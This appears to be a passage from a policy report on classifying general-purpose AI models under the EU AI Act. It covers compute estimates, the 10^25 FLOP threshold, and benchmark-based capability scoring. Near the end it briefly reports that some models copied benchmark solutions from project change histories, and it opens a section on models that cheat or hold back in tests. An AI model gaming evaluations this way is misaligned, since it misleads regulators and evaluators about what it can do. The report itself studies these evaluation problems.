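The model has the same number of parameters and training tokens in each case. Privately generating about 450 billion tokens would be enough to take it over the threshold. A compliance officer who knows only the parameters and training tokens will calculate 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP each time and misclassify the model in the second and third cases.

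A provider that notifies the Commission must report its compute estimate to two significant figures, so 1.01 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25. The Act counts only values above 10^25, so a tool that applies the same threshold to the rounded figure will place the model outside the systemic-risk class. The tool should use the unrounded estimate instead.

The total can also grow after release. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, and tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute for all of that time. At 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, this model would reach the threshold after further training on about 150 billion tokens. A provider that stopped counting at release would be taking a risk. It could argue that recital 111 refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", which could exclude later training, but the Commission quotes those words in its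 guidelines and still asks for lifetime monitoring.

### The 30% margin and the estimate before training

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as the estimate is accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The European Commission allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to get, especially before training is complete.

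For an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin runs from about 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. Turning such a range into a probability requires further assumptions about how the errors are distributed.

The duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, not the top of the range. A company with a careful estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 must keep monitoring its compute, but it doesn't have to notify just because the true figure might be 1.29 × 10^25.

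The margin doesn't change the threshold, however. If better records later show a total of 1.2 × 10^25, the estimate was accurate enough under the guidelines, but the model was always above the threshold. The guidelines don't cover how the Commission would treat the missed notification. Since the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, a documented estimate made in good faith would presumably help the provider.

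The provider must make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, because it plans the run and allocates the chips in advance. At that stage most of the inputs are plans. The provider knows how many chips it has reserved, but it must forecast their utilisation and may not have decided how much synthetic data to generate or fine-tuning to do.

A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can be sure that its model falls in the systemic-risk class even if it is wrong about all of this. For the 110-billion-parameter model, a decision about synthetic data halfway through training could start the two-week deadline. Someone has to tell the engineers who make that decision that it has legal consequences, because they may not know.

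### Firms that modify another company's model

Compute estimates also matter to firms that fine-tune someone else's model, because of the one-third rule for modifications. That rule is only an indicative criterion for the Commission's test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. For dense models, a third of the original training compute covers about a third as many tokens as the original training. A firm modifying the 110-billion-parameter model would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or five trillion tokens, which is far more than most fine-tuning uses.

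If the 110-billion-parameter model is not in the systemic-risk class, the default threshold for firms that can't know or estimate the original figure is much lower, at about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 50 billion tokens. A firm that trains this model on another trillion tokens is therefore a provider under the default, but wouldn't be if it knew the original compute, so it has a good reason to ask the original developer before it starts.

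The duties of a modifier who becomes a new provider depend on whether the original was a systemic-risk model. If it was not, the modifier has to document only the modification and the data it added. If it was, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

This should be rare. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed in its 2025 consultation draft that no existing modification had used a third of 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines likewise say few modifications are likely to meet the one-third criterion for now, and describe the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

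The criterion leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose training the 110-billion-parameter model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another firm fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^23 more, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^25. If the original provider had done the fine-tuning, it would have to notify the Commission. But the other firm used only about 2% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the criterion, and the original model is still below the threshold. It seems that nobody would have to notify the Commission about the modified model, unless the modification changed its capabilities enough to count as significant despite the small amount of compute.

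### Estimates by outsiders

People outside the company can use the same two formulas, but they often have to guess the inputs. When a developer publishes the size of both the model and its training set, an outside estimate can be about as good as the developer's own. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta has published the number of parameters (405 billion) and training tokens (about 15.6 trillion), and 6 × P × D gives the same result. Even an error of 30% would leave the model well above the threshold.

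Training compute is much harder to determine for closed models. Digital Magazin notes that exact figures for proprietary models have not been officially released and that the numbers in circulation are estimates. An outsider may have to infer a closed model's size from its speed and price, its training data from what similar models used, or its total compute from what is known about the developer's data centres.

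Errors in the parameter count and the token count multiply. Suppose an analyst is confident that a dense model has between 100 and 400 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on between 5 and 20 trillion tokens. Each input is uncertain by a factor of four, so the compute is uncertain by a factor of sixteen, from 3 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This range includes the 10^25 threshold, so the analyst can't tell which side the model is on. If both inputs were twice as large, the compute would still be uncertain by a factor of sixteen, but the range would start at 1.2 × 10^25, and the analyst could be confident that the model was over the threshold. A very rough estimate is therefore good enough for a model far above 10^25.

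Outside estimates based on a model's size also tend to be too low, because they leave out private synthetic data, discarded samples and much of the fine-tuning, which outsiders rarely know about. An estimate slightly above the threshold is therefore stronger evidence that a model belongs in the class than an estimate slightly below it is that the model doesn't.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has tried to count the models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. It identified at least 201, and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For almost two in five of these models, the available information did not clearly show whether they exceeded the threshold.

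The same difficulty is likely to arise more often at the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Some will presumably land close to the threshold.

The Commission knows more than other outsiders because providers must describe how they reached their estimates, and the Commission can demand further information. It can easily check a provider's multiplication, but it relies on the provider for the parameter count, token count and utilisation. This reliance is the weakness behind the open letter Uuk summarised.

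One practical check would be to ask for an estimate by each method. If the two differ by far more than the margins allow, at least one input is wrong. The token count appears mainly in the developer's own records, whereas chip-hours also appear in the bills and logs of whoever runs the data centre.

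## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Even an exact compute figure is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities. It separates the largest models from those trained with a thousandth of the compute, but when two models are within a factor of about five of each other, data quality and training method can matter more. The 10^25 threshold therefore includes models that have fallen behind the frontier (the most advanced models of the day) and misses some strong models trained with less compute.

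### The case for compute

Much of the argument for compute thresholds goes back to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which calls training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Erben, Negele and colleagues applied the argument to the AI Act in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), one of six external studies that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published in October 2025. Heim co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent endorsements.

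The main evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They relate a language model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. In the version Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is proportional to C^-0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Erben and colleagues point to the same pattern across 231 language models.

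Loss and capability are different, though. According to Erben and colleagues, compute helps predict a model's average performance over many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. The Act compares models' capabilities in general, so the average is arguably the right thing to predict. But a serious harm may depend on one ability, such as finding security holes in software, which compute predicts poorly.

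A stronger argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before they have a trained model to test. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that the model will exceed the threshold. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test, but usually can't cut compute drastically without losing real capability.

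Supporters also argue that compute is easy to check, but most of the figures used to calculate it come from the provider. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests comparing these figures with data from the cloud companies that rent out chips. However, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and, according to the paper, comprehensive checks are probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither EU nor US rules had established an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

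Heim and Koessler also call compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend using it only as an initial filter to decide which models need a closer look. The Act gives the threshold more weight, because crossing it normally brings the full set of duties.

### Hooker's critique

Erben and colleagues summarise a 2024 critique of compute thresholds by the AI researcher Sara Hooker. She argued that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones. She also objected that training compute leaves out data quality and optimisation techniques, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date. In her view, neither the EU's 10^25 nor the 10^26 in a US executive order (since revoked) had a clear scientific justification. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) later criticised the Act's one-dimensional thresholds for departing from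 its technologically neutral approach.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They answer that the Commission can designate strong small models, so the threshold doesn't need to catch every one. That is a fair defence of the law as a whole, but in making it they concede Hooker's point about compute. Unlike the presumption, which applies automatically, designation requires the Commission to notice the model and assess it first.

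Proponents of a compute threshold have a better answer to the charge that the number is arbitrary. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not to mark a fixed level of capability. This fits the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. But it works only if someone keeps updating the threshold and the models trained with the most compute are still the most capable.

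### What loosens the link

**Algorithmic efficiency.** Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts existing estimates of this progress at between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, and some other estimates are as high as 60-fold. The differences are enormous once they compound. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At different rates of progress, matching it would later take:

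| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 7.0 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 5.3-fold | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 3.5 × 10^23 | 9.7 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match GPT-4 using less compute than the threshold after about 15 months. The fastest rate, 60-fold, can't have held for three years. If it had, ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations per second, could finish the last run in the table in about ten seconds, and nobody trains a GPT-4 equivalent that quickly. That rate could at most describe a short period of catching up.

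The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Studies of loss mainly capture improvements in pre-training, while studies of benchmark scores (results on standard tests) also capture better fine-tuning, learning from stronger models and practice on similar questions. Tracking the model that reaches a given score with the least compute also gives a faster rate than comparing typical models. Controlled experiments could separate these effects, but Erben and colleagues note that such experiments are prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

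**Distillation.** Because the parent model's training compute need not be counted, a distilled model can be more capable than its own training compute suggests. Erben and colleagues describe a related experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63%. Previously, the smallest model to reach 80% had about 34 billion parameters.

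These gains were on one type of problem. Small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones in reasoning across different subjects. Distillation is therefore more likely to produce a small model that matches frontier models on a few tests than one that matches them generally. A tool that relies on a single benchmark score could badly overestimate such a model's capabilities.

Until recently, developers spent little of their compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Erben and colleagues guess that one common type of fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, post-training took about 20% of the total. It increased compute by only a quarter over pre-training alone, but improved reasoning disproportionately. Erben and colleagues wrote that they would not have expected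 such a shift a year earlier, and they warn against generalising from one model.

They also describe how this trend could go further. If developers repeatedly improved the same pre-trained model with post-training that used little compute, its capabilities would rise while total compute barely increased. They think this would make compute thresholds useless, but they saw no sign of it happening in 2025.

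OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, suggests a milder version of this. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. Epoch attributed the drop to a shift towards post-training on a smaller base model, and expected it to be temporary. This supports Hooker's claim that ranking models by compute can put two leading models in the wrong order, even when they come from the same company. It is still consistent with the scaling laws, which compare models trained in similar ways.

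A model can often solve harder problems, with no change in its training compute, if it writes out a long chain of reasoning or produces many answers and picks the best. A dense model with 110 billion parameters does about 2.2 × 10^11 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each token it generates. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP, and a 50,000-token chain of reasoning takes a hundred times as much.

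*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the former US one covered the computation a model uses when answering. Erben and colleagues deliberately leave it out because they expect firms further down the supply chain to decide how much of it to use. That reasoning fits a firm that asks someone else's model the same question a hundred times, but it fits OpenAI's o1 less well, because OpenAI trained that model to reason at length before answering.

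### Models above the line that have fallen behind

The threshold is meant to find the most advanced models, so a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP that is no longer near the frontier is a false positive. Many false positives were classified correctly at first. GPT-4, for example, was among the best models in the world in 2023 and became a false positive only because other models improved.

In its most recent detailed list, from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule them out. It did not count variants of the same base model separately, so the number of products built on these models was much higher.

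Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of the 33 models. Nine of these are below 2 × 10^25, and the largest, xAI's Grok-3, is at 4.6 × 10^26. The threshold is about half of GPT-4's compute but about a forty-sixth of that of Grok-3, which was released less than two years after GPT-4. A class with such a wide range of compute is very unlikely to contain only models that match the most advanced.

The list is uncertain. Epoch AI inferred several of the compute figures from the models' benchmark scores, so using those models as evidence that compute predicts capability would be circular. The estimate for Inflection-2.5 was 8.4 × 10^24, based on its developer's comparison with GPT-4, but Epoch AI raised it to 10^25 because an earlier, weaker model from the same company had used that much.

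Forecasts of how many models will exceed the threshold range from 25 to 2,007 in Erben et al., for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. A count near the upper end would overwhelm any regulator. Epoch AI's list had already passed 25 models by mid-2025, so the lower end is out of date.

These errors cost providers money and take up the AI Office's time. The provider of an outdated model, such as one from 2023, can argue that the model presents no systemic risk, but the AI Office still has to read the argument, which leaves it less time for new models.

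### Strong models below the line

The opposite error, a false negative, is a model that matches the most advanced ones with less than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's data offers a partial test. To see how well benchmark scores reveal compute, it took models with known compute, left each one or each family out in turn, and estimated the missing figures from the scores of the others:

| Model | Actual FLOP | FLOP implied by its scores |
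|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3, middle size | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 or 4.6 × 10^25 |

Llama 3 405B has two estimates because Epoch AI left it out once alone and once with the rest of its family. The middle Llama 3 model and Qwen2.5 72B were both below the threshold but scored like models above it. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with almost five times its compute, which would still be below the threshold. No model above the threshold scored like one below it.

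On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. This error is a useful measure of how loosely training compute and capability are linked, but it may understate the looseness. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it didn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, for which it expected a different relationship.

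Qwen2.5 72B shows that the threshold can miss models as capable as some of those it catches. It is less clear whether the model met the Act's definition, which depends on a comparison with the best models. Scoring like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't put it at the frontier, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, which came out earlier, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek's later models are a stronger case. DeepSeek reported that V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. R1 is a further-trained version of V3. If post-training took 20% of R1's total compute, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold.

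Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown "that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. In the same statement, he described the large number of models above the threshold, so by spring 2025 the Commission had publicly acknowledged both kinds of error. If Regnier was right about DeepSeek's capabilities, its model arguably belonged in the systemic-risk class from the start, even though the presumption didn't apply.

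Models like these also undermine one way of checking compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the provider may have under-reported it. But efficient training can produce the same pattern. DeepSeek-V2 would have looked like a model whose developer had hidden almost four-fifths of its compute.

### Moving the threshold

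The Commission has a duty to keep the threshold up to date but had not changed it by July 2026. Regnier said in 2025 that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" but did not commit to a figure. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission still had not committed to one.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, with reviews twice a year. They also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. Applied to the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the options look like this:

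| Threshold | Models at or above it |
|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | 25, two of them at exactly 10^25 |
| A tenth of the largest run (4.6 × 10^25) | 6 |
| Raise to 10^26 | 2 |

Eight more models on the list have no figure, and some of them may be above the higher thresholds too.

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 FLOP gives providers a number they can plan around, but the class of models above it grows every year, and a smaller share of them are near the frontier. Some of this growth is justified, because efficiency gains make models just above the threshold more capable over time. A regulator concerned with absolute danger might want to keep all of these models in the class. But the Act defines the class relative to the most advanced models, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP fits the definition less and less well.

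Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would temporarily remove most of the false positives. In Epoch AI's median forecast, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about 18 months of growth. Epoch expected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 forecast ranged from 61 in the slowest scenario to 528 in the fastest. These figures cover only models that meet Epoch's criteria for notability, so the true numbers are probably higher.

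A higher threshold would also miss more strong models. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right and GPT-5 took less, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, from the presumption. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is rough, so GPT-5 might still have been above the threshold. But a regulator considering 10^26 should check such cases first, because any leading model below the new threshold would be covered only if it were designated.

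**Tying the threshold to the largest model** would let it rise with the frontier without a new decision each time. But every provider's classification would then depend on a competitor's compute, which may be known only from outside estimates. If the Grok-3 figure were off by up to 30%, a threshold set at a tenth of it could fall anywhere from 3.2 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^25, a range that includes eight of the 25 models. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. A company that announced an enormous training run would raise the threshold for all models, including its own smaller ones.

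Lowering the compute threshold is the only change that would automatically bring in models like DeepSeek's. To include V3, the threshold would have to fall to about a third of its present level, which would also add many older and weaker models. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort and prefer to deal with strong small models by other means. Out-Law wrote in 2025 that a higher threshold would suit the Commission's efforts to reduce regulatory burdens. If the Commission raises it, fewer providers will face duties because of compute alone, and the classification of more models will depend on evidence of what they can do.

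## Can capabilities be measured well enough to decide the class?

Test scores can show that a model is far behind the most advanced ones or well ahead of an older one. They usually can't determine the class of a borderline model, because the result can change with the software used in the test, the answers to a dozen questions or the way cheating is handled. There is also no official capability threshold, since Article 51 doesn't specify a test or score.

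The most detailed proposal for filling this gap is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's six external studies. Its method combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and uses a reference model's number as the threshold. The proposal doesn't bind the Commission, and it leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

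### From several scores to one number

The regulator begins by choosing the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend tests that researchers already accept (more than 100 citations is one sign), that measure general abilities, and that cost no more than about $1,000 or three days' work to run. They suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA Diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes
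- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics set
- HumanEval, short programming problems
- SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software
- MLE-bench, machine-learning engineering tasks

The last two are expensive, so providers would run only a subset of each. The study's worked example uses the first four.

Next, the regulator builds a table of many models' scores on these tests (33 models in the example). To put the tests on a common scale, Hobbhahn and colleagues subtract each test's average from its scores and divide the results by the test's spread.

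They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many measurements in a few. Each model is a point with four coordinates, one for each test. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction along the cloud's length, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret a model's position in that direction as its general capability. This component accounts for 69% of the variation between the models, so almost a third of the differences, such as an unusual strength in programming, don't show up in the score.

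The result is a formula that any provider can use:

S = 3.27G + 2.60M + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here S is the total, and G, M, L and H are the scores on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, each between 0 and 1.

On the common scale, the tests have nearly equal weights, from 23% to 26%. The formula's weights differ more because they apply to the raw scores. A percentage point on GPQA Diamond counts about 1.65 times as much as one on HumanEval.

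Finally, the regulator picks a reference model and compares other models' scores with its score. The example arbitrarily uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. The study also offers a simpler version, a weighted average of the raw scores, with weights taken from the analysis or set by the regulator.

To save money, testing would stop early for weak models, starting with any that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The next cutoffs are 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, but the wording doesn't make clear whether a model has to miss one or both to drop out. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% and 45.2%, so it would drop out only if missing one cutoff is enough. The percentages are only illustrative, but a tool would need a definite rule for combining the cutoffs.

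### A worked score and its sampling error

Suppose a provider tests a new model and gets these results:

| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.80 | 2.60 | 2.08 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.70 | 3.27 | 2.29 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.07 |
| HumanEval | 0.85 | 1.98 | 1.68 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| **Total** | | | **2.87** |

The total is far above GPT-4o's 0.99. It is also just above the 2.79 of OpenAI's o1-preview and below the 3.11 of its o3-mini.

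A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so its score has sampling error. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 0.70 has a 95% margin of about ±0.064. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 0.85 has a margin of about ±0.055. The other two benchmarks have many more questions and add little uncertainty. With the formula's weights, the margin on the total is about ±0.24, mostly from GPQA Diamond because it has the largest weight and few questions.

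The model's score is therefore between 2.63 and 3.11. The model is clearly above the line if GPT-4o is the reference, but the test is inconclusive if the reference is o1-preview or o3-mini. The reference score also has a sampling error, which raises the margin on the difference from o3-mini to about ±0.33 if the two errors are independent. The margin would be smaller if both models tended to fail the same questions.

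The simpler version has the same problem. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, in the order of the table, the model scores 0.80, with a margin of about ±0.02. If the reference were 0.81, the provider could not safely conclude that its model was below it.

A regulator could make sampling error matter much less by defining the line as a score on these exact questions, but the class would then depend on performance on that one test. The Act's definition concerns capabilities, which should carry over to other questions.

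To check how stable their ranking is, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the scores. The new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 with the original (1 is complete agreement), which means that about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Dropping any one benchmark had a similar effect. They call the method robust enough for practical purposes, although their annex describes the tests as preliminary. These tests measure changes across the whole ranking, but a regulator would need to know how many models cross the line. Mistral Large, for example, missed the GPT-4o line by 0.05, about a fifth of its sampling margin.

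### A line that moves

The formula measures a model's distance from the line, but the line's position depends on which model is used as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk. Nine of the 33 models reach the line if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do if it is o1-preview.

The study shows how quickly a reference model becomes outdated. The example dates from February 2025, and by July, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. The capability line has to move because the Act compares each model with "the most advanced" ones. An unchanged model can therefore drop below the line when a competitor releases a better one.

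The study recommends updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. The new threshold should separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest model outside that group. This is somewhat circular, since the regulator must decide which models belong to the group before it can set the threshold. The scores help with that decision, especially if they show a wide gap between two groups of models, but the 33 scores in the example are spread fairly evenly around the GPT-4o line.

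Six months may also be too long. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the benchmark's standard conditions. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under the same conditions.

Even so, a capability score can correct some of the compute threshold's errors. In the study's table, DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 1.83 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.11, though both are below the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which is above it at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 0.52. If GPT-4o were the reference, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B would have high-impact capabilities and Llama 3.1 405B would not. The Llama model would still be presumed to have them because of its training compute, so a tool would have to report both results.

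### Do the suggested benchmarks still separate the best models?

Most benchmarks in the suggested basket are probably too easy or too flawed to rank the best models of 2026. In the study's table, o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 97.0% on HumanEval and 95.2% on MATH level 5. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart, and they expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon. GPQA Diamond had the most room left of the four, with a top score of 71.7%, but developers have had more than a year and a half to improve on that score.

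Scores near the maximum leave little room for models to differ. If one model got 96% on all four tests and another got 97%, their totals would differ by 0.10. The sampling margin on that difference would be about ±0.15, so the totals couldn't reliably rank them.

Under the study's definition, a benchmark might not count as saturated soon enough. The three best models must be within one percentage point of its ceiling. On HumanEval, that allows each model only one wrong answer out of 164. If mislabelled questions keep every model at 96%, the benchmark never meets the definition unless the regulator lowers the ceiling, which the study would allow.

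A new basket of tests could include harder ones, but these tend to be smaller or more expensive. The study suggests a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, on which a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

### The same model under different test conditions

More questions reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the test fails to bring out what the model can do. Testers use prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time to get a model's best performance, a process they call elicitation.

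In the study's own table, DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 and ranked 31st out of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, ranked fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the run as broken, but the error was easy to spot because R1 was well known and the result was clearly implausible. With a less well-known model, it could easily go unnoticed. R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would also have stopped the process at the first cutoff, so nobody would have run the later tests that might have exposed the mistake.

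Another entry is too high, or at least very hard to believe. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a score of 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview's. The study filled a few gaps in the table by calculation, which may explain this score. Entries like this also affect the weights for every other model.

The problem persists. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's harness, the software that presents the games to the model and carries out its moves, deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

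ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported the newer model's results under two harnesses. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every model the same minimal interface in its Standard harness, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its maximum-effort score with the Standard harness.

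A common harness lets people compare models on equal terms, while an adapted one comes closer to what customers can get from a model. A classification could use either, as long as the tested and reference models are run under the same conditions. If the threshold were set at Astra's 99.9% and a provider tested an identical model with the Standard harness, the provider would conclude that its model was 37 points short.

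Some published comparisons mix scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. A mapping tool that collects published scores automatically would probably repeat the mistake.

Hobbhahn and colleagues think maximum elicitation is unnecessary because the regulator needs only the relative differences between models. That works if weak test conditions lower all scores by a similar amount. The broken R1 run shows that they may not, and we can't tell from Astra's loss of 37 points how much a competitor's model would lose.

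Testing a model with a harness also raises a legal complication, because a harness is part of a system and the Act classifies models. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, argues that assessors should look beyond the model to the components that affect its performance, but leaves open how far those components should count. RTR lists access to tools among the criteria for designation, which supports testing a model with its tools at least in designation cases.

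### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A model may have seen the test questions during training, so its score may partly reflect memory. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used data from the MATH benchmark to train GPT-4. MATH level 5 is in the proposed basket.

Test answers that leak into a model's training data normally make that model look too capable. But if they inflate the reference model's score, they raise the threshold, and a competing model trained without the leaked answers may wrongly fall below it.

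Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks so that providers can test their own models, but public questions are the most likely to end up in training data. They suggest the regulator could keep a hidden test set, which would help detect memorisation. But providers could then no longer reproduce the whole assessment.

Some benchmark questions are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The audit found that 59.4% of these had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected many working solutions.

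These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for its model. But they mean that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%.

Faulty tests can also reward memorisation. If a test accepts only the original repair to a program, a model that has memorised that repair will pass, while a more capable model may score lower because it wrote a different repair that also works.

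OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI has an interest in this debate because these benchmarks rank its models. But its audits are specific enough for others to check, and a regulator choosing a basket of benchmarks would need the same kind of review. A citation count, one of the suggested signs of acceptance, would not have revealed these faults.

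### Models that cheat or hold back

Testers have to decide how to score cheating, such as copying from a change history, and this decision can matter more than anything else in the evaluation.

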